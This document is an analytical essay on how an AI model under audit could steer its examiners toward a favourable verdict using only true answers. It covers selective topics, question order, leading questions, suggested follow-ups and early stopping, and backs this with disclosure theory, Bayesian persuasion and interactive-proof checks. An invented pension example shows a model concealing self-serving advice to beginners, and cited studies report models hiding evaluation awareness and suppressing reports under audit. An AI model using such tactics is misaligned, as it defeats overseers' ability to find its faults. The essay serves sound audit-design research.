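# Can an AI model steer the people examining it by choosing which questions are asked?

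## How a model comes to shape the questions in its own examination

Interpretability is the study of how AI models work and what they are disposed to do. Researchers often examine the numbers inside a model, but they can also put questions to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The person who asks is the interpreter, or the auditor if the aim is to decide whether the model is acceptable for some use. Some researchers now want the model to suggest topics, ask its own questions and guide the interpreter's learning. The model would then help select the evidence about itself, and it could lead the interpreter to a wrong conclusion without giving a false answer. Steering means influencing the interpreter's conclusion through the choice of questions, their order, their wording or when they stop.

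In this invented example, an auditor at a pension company has an afternoon to decide whether a model may advise customers about funds. She asks how it handles fees. The model answers, truthfully, that it states the annual charge of every fund it mentions. It adds that mistakes do the most harm to people close to retirement, so she may want to look there next. She asks a dozen retirement questions and gets careful replies. The model then suggests currency risk, followed by the rules on early withdrawal, and again answers correctly. Towards five o'clock, it says they have covered the main headings of its instructions and offers to write up the findings. She approves the model without discovering that it recommends the company's own, more expensive funds to customers who mention being new to investing. It would have told her this if she had asked about beginners.

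### Looking inside a model and talking with it

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) uses the word "inspective" for methods that look inside a model. These methods do not need the model's cooperation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent one from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The team trained one copy of a model to turn activations, the numbers that carry its internal state at a given moment, into a written description, and another copy to rebuild the activations from that description alone. If the rebuilt activations closely match the originals, the description held real information. The training does not force the descriptions to be faithful, so the team checked its findings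 with other methods. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was under evaluation and did not say so.

Kim and colleagues define agentic interpretability as a method that "proactively assists human understanding in a multi-turn interactive process". They list three core properties. The first is proactive assistance, which means the model offers clarifications nobody requested, suggests areas to explore and changes its approach according to what the user seems to need. The second is multi-turn interaction, since understanding builds up over a long dialogue. The third is a mutual mental model. The model keeps track, explicitly or not, of what the user knows and has misunderstood, and uses this to help the user form a better mental model of it.

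Kim and colleagues argue for letting the model take the initiative by comparing it to a teacher. Without information about its listener, a model can explain the right thing only by luck or by explaining a great deal. A good teacher finds tasks just beyond what the student can do alone. They are interested in knowledge that humans lack, such as the chess concepts that researchers extracted from AlphaZero and then taught to grandmasters. A student who lacks a concept cannot ask for it by name, so someone else has to bring it up. Kim and colleagues also imagine a model trained on the whole history of a software project, which could show its developers patterns they had overlooked.

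This is a good argument, but a teacher's initiative is most useful when the learner does not know what to ask, and that learner is badly placed to notice what the teacher left out. Kim and colleagues partly accept this. They warn that focusing on interaction may make an examination less complete and so miss important behaviours of deceptive or misaligned models, and they recommend inspective methods for high-stakes work such as auditing for hidden goals. They do suggest that questioning a model while altering its internals might expose a deceiver. They think the conversational approach should be developed now, while models are still largely cooperative.

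Auditors cannot simply leave the hard cases to inspection, though. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term agenda of fully understanding neural networks, towards work that can help safety within about 6 to 18 months. One reason is concern that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch less as the model leaves more of its thinking out of what it writes. Conversation may be getting less revealing before inspection can replace it.

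Models are already involved in their own examinations in other ways. *when the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites Anthropic's system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4.6. Under time pressure, staff had used the model to debug the software that ran its own evaluations. The card notes the risk that a misaligned model could "influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities".

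### Five ways to steer

The most obvious way for a model to shape the questions is to pick the topics. Time is short in any audit, so discussing one topic leaves less time for others. In the pension example, the model spends the afternoon on retirement and so avoids discussing beginners without ever refusing to.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, worked out when a model gains from drawing scrutiny away. In their set-up the model answers a question and then reports, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much each part of the input influenced the answer. A checker with a limited budget alters some of the parts and sees whether the answer changes. It seems sensible to spend the checks on the parts that the model calls important. But suppose a part truly changes the answer with probability Δ, the model reports p, and the checker runs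 n trials. The model's expected penalty for that part is then

(p − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ)/n.

The second term is sampling noise, which penalizes even a perfectly honest report whenever a check takes place. A report of zero for every part triggers no checks, so it incurs no penalty.

Suppose there are two parts, each with Δ = 0.5, and the checker uses the model's report to choose one and examines it with three trials. An honest model loses about 0.083 and a silent one loses nothing. If the checker instead picks the part at random, the honest model still loses 0.083 but the silent one loses 0.333. Zhang and colleagues recommend a mixture, with some checks reserved for parts chosen without regard to the report. With these numbers, the reserved share must be more than a quarter of the budget for honesty to beat silence, and more trials per check lower that threshold. Five commercial models, told the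 payoffs explicitly, almost always switched between suppression and honest reporting as the audit rule changed. Under-reporting is a false statement, so this is not steering by true answers, but the same incentive exists in any audit where the examiner uses the model's own account of what matters to decide where to look.

A model can also steer the auditor through the order of the questions. It might lead the auditor through twenty careful replies before a careless one, so that the careless one looks like a slip. It can also build an assumption into a question. If it asks, "Shall we look at why my fund advice is so cautious?" and the auditor says yes, the auditor begins explaining the caution before anyone has established that the advice is cautious.

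There is good evidence that models do both when they have a goal. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested 12 model configurations on 160 scenarios, each with three facts in favour of a decision and three against. Every model wrote one neutral summary and one on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as getting more people to enrol. The goal hardly changed which facts appeared, and the largest shift in coverage was less than a tenth of one fact per summary. It changed the order more, moving a favourable fact ahead of an adverse one in roughly 4 to 17 more pairs out of every hundred, depending on the model. Wording changed most, by 0.15 to 0.30 on a scale from −1 (against the goal) to 1 (for it). For example, calling a maximum cost "just $8,900" makes it sound low without changing the figure.

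The benchmark scores the text, not what readers come to believe, and the experimenters supplied the goals. It may also understate how much a model could leave out during an audit. Omitting one of six listed facts is easy to notice, but an audit has no list of everything that could come up.

Suggested follow-ups work at a smaller scale than the choice of topics. Suppose the auditor gets a slightly odd reply about the company's own funds. The model offers to explain how it calculates the charge, she accepts, and she doesn't return to the question of who receives that recommendation. People often accept such offers. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) analysed 825,000 exchanges that 300 users donated from their histories. Users followed a direction proposed by the model in 18.3% of exchanges and passed over a proposal in another 24.6%, so they accepted about two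 in five proposals. The share of conversations with at least one accepted suggestion rose from about 11% to almost 50% after the release of GPT-4o. GPT-4o labelled the exchanges, so some labels may be wrong. These were also everyday chats about health, money or email, and a professional auditor may well be warier.

*Enhanced Self-Learning with Epistemologically-Informed LLM Dialogue* (2026) describes a study tool that proposes follow-up questions. One user was glad to learn faster "without having to rack my brain thinking up questions myself", but participants could not fully tell how the tool came up with its questions. An auditor who relies on a model's suggested questions in this way saves effort but loses track of which questions she would otherwise have asked.

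The last way a model can shape the questions is by ending the inquiry. In the pension example, it could truthfully say "We have been through the main headings," which sounds like a reason to stop. Kim and colleagues recommend that the model write a summary at the end of a conversation, so that people can check their understanding and compare notes. This helps with misunderstandings but not with subjects that never came up, because a faithful summary has the same gaps as the conversation.

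### Steering with and without intent

The auditor may see the same thing whether or not the model is trying to mislead her. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) treats incentives, intent, covertness and harm as separate questions about an AI system's influence on people. For intent, *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses a definition that avoids claims about machine minds. Under it, a system intends a behaviour if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. A model would therefore intend to keep the conversation on retirement if it did so because it had worked out that questions about beginners would lose it the approval.

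A model trained to please could steer its examination without planning to. Developers reward models partly for replies that people like, and an auditor may like steady progress better than awkward discoveries. If training favoured suggestions that left people satisfied, the model could come to propose subjects on which it does well, even with no representation of the audit's verdict. Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with or validate what the user already believes, is a better-known form of this, and experiments have measured it. Users often prompt it themselves. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), a study of health conversations with chatbots, contrasts "Will this drug work for my condition?" with "What would be the best drug for my condition?". The first is a leading question, which invites a yes and keeps the conversation on one drug.

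In other cases the model merely follows the user's first guess. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) tested an AI system that diagnoses problems through dialogue. The researchers ran each of ten cases twice, once with a plausible but wrong guess from the user about the cause. The guess could change both which explanations the system explored and which one it chose, although the correct explanation stayed among the candidates in most cases. Ten hand-picked cases are weak evidence of how common this is, but they show how it can happen. An auditor who already suspects a problem with fees can spend the whole day on fees if the model never suggests looking elsewhere.

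Neither the wish to please nor deference to a first guess requires deception. The model says nothing false, conceals nothing it was asked about and is not trying to influence what the auditor concludes. It may not even know of the fault. Kim and colleagues observe that models have little understanding of why they perform well or badly. A model that copes poorly with long documents, for instance, may not know to suggest that topic. Their warning about deceptive models is therefore too narrow, because a cooperative model can leave the same gap in an audit without saying anything that a perfect lie detector would flag.

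### What a direct test would measure

A direct test needs a model with a known fault. *AuditBench* (2026) provides models with deliberately inserted misaligned behaviours, which auditors try to find without prior knowledge of them. One of its scoring questions is whether a tool's output would point such an auditor towards the hidden behaviour, which is close to the subject of steering.

The experimenters would then randomly assign each interpreter to use questions proposed by the model, questions they choose themselves, or questions drawn by lot. The answers must be true in every group. Afterwards, all the interpreters predict what the model will do on new inputs, which is how Kim and colleagues propose to test a person's understanding of a model. Those inputs must come from the whole range of the model's use. If they came only from the subjects of the conversation, the pension auditor would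 score very well. Steering would show up as extra error towards a particular verdict among the interpreters whom the model led, whereas confusion would produce errors in both directions. Repeating the experiment with and without a reason for the model to hide its fault, and with and without a wrong first guess from the interpreter, would help to distinguish the causes.

No published study appears to do all this. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) measures roughly the right outcome. Participants predicted a chatbot's scores on several behaviours, talked with it for ten minutes and then judged it again. Their typical error was about 0.6 to 0.7 before the conversation and 0.63 to 0.73 afterwards, whether the researchers compared the judgments with the chatbot's initial, average or final behaviour. So talking to a model can leave people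 badly informed about it, but the study didn't vary who chose the questions. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) varied the format of explanations for a prediction model. People who had a conversational assistant answered 50% of the questions about the model correctly, against 47% with a question-and-answer format, a difference well within chance. An average like that can show whether explanation helps, but it could stay the same while people became more wrong about the very thing the assistant never mentioned.

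The gap has practical causes. In agentic interpretability the person's replies are part of the method, which Kim and colleagues call "human-entangled-in-the-loop", and this makes controlled comparison very hard. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, add that the interpretation depends on the path the conversation took, so two auditors of the same model conduct different examinations, and that there are too many possible paths to benchmark systematically. Kim and colleagues suggest that language models could stand in for the people. That would make the experiment cheap, but it would measure how easily one model steers another, not how easily a model steers people, which is the open question.

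The available evidence therefore comes from related problems. Economists have worked out how selectively chosen true statements affect a listener's beliefs, psychologists have measured the effects of wording and order, and accounting researchers have studied auditors who rely on explanations from the company they audit. These researchers usually fix something that a conversation with a model leaves open, such as the list of possible questions or what each side wants, so how far their results apply to such a conversation depends on what they fixed.

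## Theory: what selected but true answers do to a listener's beliefs

Economists usually study selective truth-telling in small invented games, where they can calculate exactly what a listener ought to believe. A simplified version of the pension audit allows the same calculation. Suppose a model has ten behaviours that an interpreter could check, such as how it handles fees or talks to beginners. Either the model is clean and all ten are good, or it is faulty and exactly two are bad. The interpreter thinks the two cases are equally likely. She has time for four questions, each about one behaviour. The model always answers truthfully, so a question about a bad behaviour reveals that the model is faulty.

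If she picks her four questions at random, the chance that they all miss both of a faulty model's bad behaviours is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 × 5/7 = 1/3, so she catches a faulty model two times in three. Four good answers are therefore evidence that the model is clean. Out of 100 clean models and 100 faulty ones, all the clean ones and about 33 of the faulty ones would give her four good answers, so she should put the probability that the model is clean at 100/133, or about 75%.

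Now let the model pick the questions. A faulty model has eight good behaviours and needs only four, so she never catches it. All 200 models give four good answers, half of them are clean, and the correct belief is still 50%. A naive listener, who treats evidence chosen by an interested party as if it had come up by chance, believes 75% anyway. A sceptical listener allows for the way the model chose and stays at 50%. More questions make the naive listener's position worse:

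| Questions asked | Chance of catching a faulty model with random questions | Chance if the model picks | Naive belief in "clean" after only good answers | Correct belief if the model picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 56% | 50% |
| 4 | 67% | 0% | 75% | 50% |
| 8 | 98% | 0% | 98% | 50% |
| 9 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

After eight questions, the naive listener is almost certain that the model is sound, but has learned nothing, since a faulty model could also have shown eight good behaviours. The ninth answer reveals whether the model is faulty, because a faulty model has no good behaviours left to show.

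An interpreter may not know whether the model is steering. If a faulty model steers with probability q, and the questions are otherwise random, then after four good answers the probability that the model is not faulty is 3/(4 + 2q), which is 60% at q = 1/2. These figures don't depend on whether the model intends to steer.

The 50% figure assumes that clean and faulty models propose the same sorts of question. If the interpreter knew that faults usually concern beginners, and that clean models readily discuss beginners, she could treat a model's avoidance of the subject as evidence of a fault. But she would have to know where faults tend to lie, which is often what she is trying to find out.

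### When the order of questions matters

An ideal reasoner with a fixed set of answers in front of her reaches the same conclusion in whatever order she reads them, provided the order itself carries no information. Suppose one answer is twice as likely to come from a clean model as from a faulty one, and another is three times as likely to come from a faulty one. Starting from even odds, the first takes her to 2:1 in favour of "clean" and the second to 2:3, which is 40%. In the reverse order she passes through 1:3 and also ends at 2:3. If the answers bear on each other, the steps along the way change but the end point does not, because

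P(A | clean) × P(B | A, clean) = P(A and B | clean) = P(B | clean) × P(A | B, clean),

and the same holds for a faulty model.

In a conversation, the set of answers is rarely fixed, and the order of questions matters if the interpreter can't ask every question. If the model proposes ten questions and the interpreter will only get through the first four, whoever orders the list decides which four answers the interpreter gets.

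A stopping rule has a similar effect. Suppose each reply is careful with probability 2/3 if the model is clean and 1/3 if it is faulty, so that a careful reply doubles the odds of "clean" and a careless one halves them. An interpreter who starts at even odds returns to them after reading two careful and two careless replies. Now suppose she stops and approves the model as soon as her belief that it is clean reaches 80%, or stops and rejects it as soon as that belief falls to 20%. She will approve the model if the two careful replies come first and reject it if the two careless ones do, even though the four available replies are the same.

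Her 80% would also be too high if the model knew its replies in advance and put the careful ones first. The probability of having at least two careful replies among the four is 72/81 for a clean model and 33/81 for a faulty model, and either model could then open with two careful replies. The correct belief is therefore 72/(72 + 33), or about 69%.

The order of questions also matters when later questions depend on earlier answers. Suppose the interpreter has four questions, and an answer about fund charges happens to contain a clue about how the model treats beginners. She has three questions left to follow up the clue if that answer comes first, but none if it comes fourth. The model therefore gains by leaving its most revealing subject until last, even if it then answers truthfully.

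### Treating silence as bad news

A listener can counter selective answers by drawing conclusions from what she is not shown. *Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020) illustrates this with restaurants that receive hygiene grades from A to F and may choose whether to display them. An A restaurant will display its grade, so customers can assume that a restaurant without a displayed grade did not get an A. B restaurants then want to display theirs, since customers would otherwise group them with restaurants that got lower grades. The same reasoning applies to each grade below B until only F restaurants have nothing to gain by displaying theirs. Economists call this unravelling.

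Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general version. In his model, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product. He may withhold any of them or be vague, but he may not misreport them. The buyer knows that the salesman wants to sell as much as possible. Milgrom looked for equilibria, in which neither side could do better by changing strategy and the buyer's conclusions fit how the salesman actually behaves.

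The proof relies on the salesman always being able to disclose all his data. He will choose a vaguer report only if it leaves the buyer with at least as high an opinion of the product, so the buyer's opinion is never lower than the full data would support. But a rational buyer's opinions must be right on average. If they were sometimes too high and never too low, they would be too high on average, so they can never be too high. In every equilibrium, therefore, the salesman discloses everything that matters. Milgrom acknowledges that Sanford Grossman had made essentially the same argument.

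With time for ten questions, the interpreter could use this strategy on the model by announcing that she will assume any behaviour it does not show her is bad. A clean model would then show her all ten behaviours, which a faulty model could not do.

The sceptical strategy fails when there is time for only four answers. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only k of the salesman's N facts, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the k most favourable. The buyer then infers that the remaining facts are no better than the worst one reported. This inference doesn't help the examiner in the ten-behaviour game, because she can infer from four good answers only that the other six behaviours are no better than good. Scepticism keeps her at 50% and prevents the naive mistake, but does not help her tell a clean model from a faulty one. If she counted the six unreported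 behaviours as bad, she would reject every clean model too.

### What unravelling requires

Unravelling also requires that the listener can tell when something is missing. Milgrom says explicitly that his buyer can verify statements such as "I have reported everything I know". This is why the interpreter cannot solve her problem by asking the model whether it has any faults she has missed. She can check an answer about one behaviour by testing the model on it, but she has no comparable way to check that there are no other faults. A model unaware of its own fault could also answer "no" in good faith.

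A model with evidence of its own low score can stay silent and pass for one that has no evidence. Ronald Dye started a line of work in 1985 on why people conceal evidence even from rational listeners, and a small example shows how uncertainty about what the sender knows can lead to this. Suppose models have a quality score from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and half of them have no evidence of their own score. Out of 100 models, 50 stay silent because they have nothing to show, and these average 3. If the models with evidence of a score of 1 or 2 also stay silent, they add 20 models averaging 1.5. The whole silent group then averages about 2.6, which is the score a rational listener will assume for any silent model. A model that can show a 2 is better off silent and one that can show a 3 is better off disclosing it, so the arrangement is stable. Kim and colleagues observe that models often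 do not understand why they perform well or badly, so an auditor would have to accept ignorance as a plausible reason for silence.

Disclosure costs are less of an obstacle to full disclosure. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that full disclosure remains an equilibrium as long as disclosing never costs more than the value that the worst information would imply, though equilibria with partial disclosure may also exist. Answering one more question takes a model almost no effort. The scarce resource in an audit is the interpreter's time, which limits how much she can take in, so it is closer to Milgrom's limit of k facts than to a disclosure cost.

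The listener also has to know what the speaker wants. Milgrom's buyer knows which facts the salesman would like to hide. An auditor may assume that a model wants approval, but a model with another aim, such as appearing less capable than it is, would hide different facts. The auditor would then be suspicious of the wrong omissions.

The most serious failure comes when the examiner does not know what to ask about. Suppose her list contains only eight of the ten behaviours, and the two missing ones are the bad ones. She could question the model about all eight, believe she had covered everything, and not notice that it had said nothing about the other two. Choosing questions at random from her list would not help either. Halpern and Piermont make the same point with the example of a customer who has never heard of hygiene grades, and so can conclude nothing when a restaurant does not display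 one.

They also consider people who suspect they are missing something but cannot say what. An auditor in this position can lower her confidence in general, but she cannot ask about a subject she cannot name, and her suspicion applies as much to a clean model as to a faulty one.

Agentic interpretability relies on the model to raise subjects the interpreter has missed, but a model may do this only when it benefits. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) studies a buyer who hires a contractor without knowing all the costs he might face. If the buyer is unaware only that the job could be expensive, every high-cost contractor tells her, because otherwise her offer would be too low for him to accept. But no contractor tells her when she is unaware only that the job could be cheap. A model with an interest in the verdict would readily raise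 subjects that helped its case, and the interpreter might well take that as a sign of general openness.

Selected evidence can mislead a listener even when it includes some unfavourable results. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) analyses a sender whose audience cannot tell whether data are missing or how much there was originally. A nearly optimal strategy is to claim a state that may be better than the true one, then supply a large body of real data with the mix of results that the claimed state would normally produce. For a model, this would mean admitting a believable number of small faults.

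### Persuading a listener who knows how the test was chosen

So far the sceptical listener has avoided being misled. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that someone who chooses the test can still influence what she does, even if she is perfectly rational, knows exactly how the test works and sees every result.

Their example is a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30 out of 100 defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so without evidence she acquits everyone. The prosecutor wants convictions. He decides what to investigate, such as which forensic tests to run and which witnesses to question, but must report the outcome honestly.

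An investigation that revealed the truth would produce 30 convictions. The prosecutor gets more convictions from one that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. When the judge sees a result that points to guilt, she knows the chance of guilt is exactly one half, and she convicts. She convicts 60 defendants in total, although she knows that only 30 are guilty.

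Her beliefs are correct throughout, but she loses information that a better test would have given her. She rightly convicts 30 people and rightly acquits 40, so 70 of her verdicts are correct, as many as if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the sender can gain in this way whenever the listener would not already do what he wants and a slight change in her belief would not alter her decision. An auditor who starts well below the level of confidence needed to approve a model meets both conditions.

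Suppose an examiner starts out 50% confident that a model is clean and approves it if her confidence reaches 80%. The test that gives the model the best chance of approval is one that every clean model and a quarter of the faulty ones pass. A pass then raises her confidence to exactly 80%, so she approves 62.5% of models although only half are clean.

Control over when the questioning stops can have the same effect. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe earlier work by Isabelle Brocas and Juan Carrillo on a sender who controls a flow of public signals. Suppose the model can again give careful and careless replies, but with no limit on their number, and that it cannot foresee them and can only decide when to stop. It stops once the auditor is 80% confident that it is clean. Every clean model eventually reaches that level, and a faulty one reaches it with probability 1/4, so the auditor again approves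 62.5% of models.

Choosing a flexible series of follow-ups may be equivalent to choosing a single test. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (Lou, 2023) studies a sender who runs experiments in private, picks each one based on earlier results, and cannot prove that he has shown them all. Under a condition Lou calls "continuous disclosure", this problem is equivalent to one in which the sender chooses one signal at the start.

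In Bayesian persuasion, the judge knows how often an innocent person would fail the test, which makes the judge's task easier than a real auditor's. To interpret questions that a model proposed, the auditor would need to know how often a faulty model would pass them, and this is hard to estimate without knowing what faults there might be. The theory also leaves out a clue that a real auditor might have, because the prosecutor does not know who is guilty when he designs the investigation. A model that has information about its own fault might choose a different test from the one a clean model would choose, and that choice could reveal the fault.

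### Are real people sceptical enough?

Laboratory experiments suggest that many listeners are not sceptical enough about what they are not told. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a simple game in which senders could reveal or withhold private information. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers judged the withheld information too favourably, at least without repeated feedback. Senders predicted the receivers' behaviour accurately on average, and those who expected more trust withheld more. An auditor often gets little such feedback, because she may never learn about the faults she missed.

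Part of the trouble may be that unravelling takes several steps of reasoning about what other people will do. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2025) made those steps easier by having participants decide essentially one after another instead of all at once, and separately by making disclosure cheaper. Each change increased disclosure, and together they produced virtually full disclosure. So people can behave much as the theory predicts when the reasoning is made easier, but this helps only if they can tell that someone has withheld information.

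*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the ten-behaviour game. The sender sees a hidden number and N noisy but genuine clues to it, and may show the receiver up to K of them. The receiver guesses the number, and the sender gains from a higher guess whatever the number is. The experimenters set K at 1 or 3 and N at K, 10 or 50. When N equals K, the sender can only show or hide each clue. When N is larger, the sender can fill all K slots with favourable clues, so the receiver still sees as many clues as expected.

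Senders behaved much as Milgrom's theory predicts. When many clues were available, they mostly filled their slots and showed their best clues. Receivers understood the general idea and became more sceptical as N grew, but they still guessed too high in every version of the game. They misjudged selected clues about as badly as hidden ones, but selection did more damage overall because senders used it far more often. Forcing senders to fill all K slots would make little difference when N is large, since they fill them anyway. A rule that a model must answer every audit question has the same weakness if the model chose the questions.

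Farina and colleagues call a minority of the senders "deception averse". When the hidden number was low, these senders consistently declined to show the high clues that would have misled the receiver. This made the senders' messages more informative than the theory predicts. The experiment doesn't show whether an AI model would be similarly restrained, which depends on its training.

These receivers also knew N, the number of clues the sender could choose from. Farina and colleagues told them N to separate mistakes about selection from mistakes about how much evidence existed, but note that receivers outside the laboratory often do not know it. An interpreter likewise seldom knows how many behaviours a model has. If people are too trusting when they know that the sender picked three clues out of fifty, they could easily do worse when they do not know whether it was three out of five or three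 out of five thousand.

*Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2020) provides one result on the other side. It tests whether it matters who chooses what gets checked. The sender has two numbers from 1 to 9 and wants the receiver to accept, which the receiver should do only if the numbers add up to at least 11. The sender makes a claim about both numbers, and the receiver sees the true value of one. In some sessions the receiver chose which number to see, and in others the sender did. Senders who had the choice typically revealed their higher number and exaggerated the other, but the receivers' earnings did not differ significantly between the two arrangements.

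Theory predicts that this game can turn out that way. A receiver who accepts whenever she sees a 7 or higher can make the right decision in 66 of the 81 possible cases, even if the sender always shows the higher number. This works because one high number is good evidence that the total is high, and a sender with two low numbers has no high number to show. In the ten-behaviour game, by contrast, a faulty model has eight good behaviours to show, and good answers about retirement, however many, don't make up for the bad advice it gives beginners.

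## Theory: what is guaranteed when the examiner picks the checks

A sceptical listener has to know what the speaker wants and what else it could have shown her, but an auditor often knows neither. For some kinds of claim, an auditor can avoid this problem by using interactive proofs, which computer scientists have studied since the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a statement is true. The verifier assumes nothing about the prover's motives and relies on questions that the prover could not have predicted.

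*Probabilistic Proof Systems* (Goldreich, 1994) gives the two conditions such a procedure must meet. Completeness means that the verifier accepts a true statement if the prover is honest. Soundness means that the verifier rejects a false statement at least half the time, whatever strategy the prover uses. If she repeats the procedure ten times with fresh questions, the chance that a false statement passes every time is at most 1 in 1,024.

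### Checks the prover cannot predict

Rusins Freivalds devised a simple check of this kind in 1977. It concerns matrices, which are grids of numbers that take a lot of work to multiply when they are large. Suppose the prover multiplies A by B and claims that the answer is C, where

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [2 0; 1 3], C = [4 6; 10 13],

with a semicolon between rows. The last number in C should be 12. Instead of redoing the multiplication, the verifier tosses a coin for each column to get a list t of zeros and ones. She then works out A(Bt) and Ct, which are equal if C is right. With t = (0, 1), Bt is (0, 3), so A(Bt) is (6, 12), but Ct is (6, 13) and the error is plain. The list (1, 1) also exposes it, while (1, 0) and (0, 0) miss it, so she catches this error half the time.

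She does at least as well against any other wrong answer. If C has a wrong number in column k, turning over the kth coin changes the difference between the two results, whatever the other coins show, so at most one side of that coin can make the two results match. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. Ten of these checks take about 30 million and together miss a wrong answer less than one time in a thousand.

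If the prover chose t, it could choose (1, 0) every time. All its sums would be correct, and the verifier would learn nothing about the second column, however many times it repeated the check. Goldreich explains why, in general, the questions have to be unpredictable. A prover that can foresee every question can write out the whole conversation beforehand, so the verifier might as well read a written proof. Likewise, an auditor whose questions the model can foresee gains little over reading a report the model wrote about itself.

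### When the person checking makes mistakes

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) adapts the idea to a fallible person who questions a language model about a claim. The claim and any records it refers to stay fixed. In each round, the person chooses a check, the model supplies the details she needs, and she carries out the check. She rejects the claim as soon as a check fails and accepts it once enough checks have passed. If she runs out of rounds first, she rejects it.

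The value of a passed check depends on two numbers. The false-pass bound, q, is the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly executed check, whatever the model answers. The correct-execution bound, c, is the lowest chance that the person executes the check correctly. She therefore catches a false claim with probability at least c(1 − q), and it passes with probability at most

1 − c(1 − q).

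This takes the worst case, in which every check she botches comes out as a pass.

Her evidence starts at 1, and each passed check divides it by 1 − c(1 − q). To limit the probability of accepting a false claim to δ, she accepts only when the evidence reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for a 5% error target. The rule works like a series of bets in which she stakes £1 on the first check and all her money on each later one. If the claim is false, a pass multiplies her money by 1/(1 − c(1 − q)) but has probability at most 1 − c(1 − q), and a failure loses it all. She therefore never gains on average, so her chance of turning £1 into £20 is at most one in twenty.

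The limit holds however the model adapts its answers and whenever the questioning stops. This explains a figure from the previous section, where a model that chose when to stop won approval for a quarter of its faulty versions. The auditor in that case started at even odds and approved at 80% confidence, which requires an evidence value of 4, and a threshold of 4 lets through at most a quarter of false claims. The probability that a claim is true depends on both the evidence value and how likely the claim was at the start.

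For Freivalds' check, q is 1/2. Zhang and colleagues work through a case in which c is just over 99%. The evidence reaches about 15 after four passes and about 31 after five, so the examiner can accept after the fifth. More checks would make a false acceptance rarer, but each one also gives a true claim another chance to fail, because the model may answer badly or the examiner may make a mistake. If the model answers adequately 99% of the time, a correct product passes five checks with probability at least 91%. A sixth check would lower that guaranteed minimum to below 90%.

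Redoing the whole multiplication can be less reliable than doing five small checks. A correct recalculation would catch any wrong answer, but a person may well make a mistake in a long calculation. In the same example, the examiner does it correctly about 94% of the time, so a wrong answer could get through with probability up to 6.2%, compared with 3.3% for the small checks. These reliability figures are assumptions, and if the assumed difficulty of the long calculation were halved, it would also meet the 5% target.

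### A schedule with 100 requirements

Their main example is closer to an audit. A language model proposes a schedule of ten conference sessions and claims that it has no conflicts. Before the conversation starts, the organizer lists every requirement the schedule must meet. Ten requirements cover whether each session's speakers and room are available, and each of the 45 pairs of sessions adds two more, one about rooms and one about speakers. In each round she draws one of these 100 requirements at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records.

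A schedule with a single conflict passes a random check 99 times in 100, so q is 0.99. If she executes checks correctly 90% of the time, the combined bound is 1 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.991. After n passes her evidence is (1/0.991)ⁿ, and this reaches 20 when

n ≥ ln 20 / (−ln 0.991) = 2.9957 / 0.00904 ≈ 331.4.

She therefore needs 332 passes. If she has time for only 20 rounds, a perfect run takes her evidence from 1 to about 1.2.

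Checking the whole list once would be quicker. Some of the 332 checks make up for her slips and for drawing the same requirement twice, but even an organizer who never slipped or repeated a draw would need 95 checks for a 95% chance of finding the one conflict. If any slip could lead her to reject a correct schedule, and she gets each check right 90% of the time, that schedule has practically no chance of passing all 332 checks.

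Random checks save work when a false claim must be wrong in many places. Freivalds' check is efficient because, for any wrong product, at least half of the possible lists reveal the error. If the organizer cared only about schedules with ten or more conflicts, q would fall to 0.9 and 32 passes would be enough.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, find a similar dividing line for long computations that call on human judgement many times, such as deciding whether every passage of a contract is correct. They show that a single prover can convince a verifier who looks at only a few of those judgements, provided that changing a small fraction of them would not change the result. Earlier work proved that such a method cannot work for every computation, because the result may depend on every judgement being right. Researchers turned to debate between two AI systems partly to get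 round this limit. Spot checks are hard to rely on in an audit for one hidden fault, because a single bad behaviour can change the verdict.

### When the model influences the choice

Suppose the organizer lets the model pick the requirement to check. If its schedule has one conflict, it can propose any of the 99 requirements that hold and answer truthfully. The false schedule then always passes, so q is 1 and the combined bound is 1 − c × 0 = 1. Each pass divides her evidence by 1, so her evidence stays the same however many times the schedule passes. Checking more carefully would not help, because c no longer affects the result. She would learn something only if she made the model go through the entire list, as the ninth question did in the ten-behaviour game.

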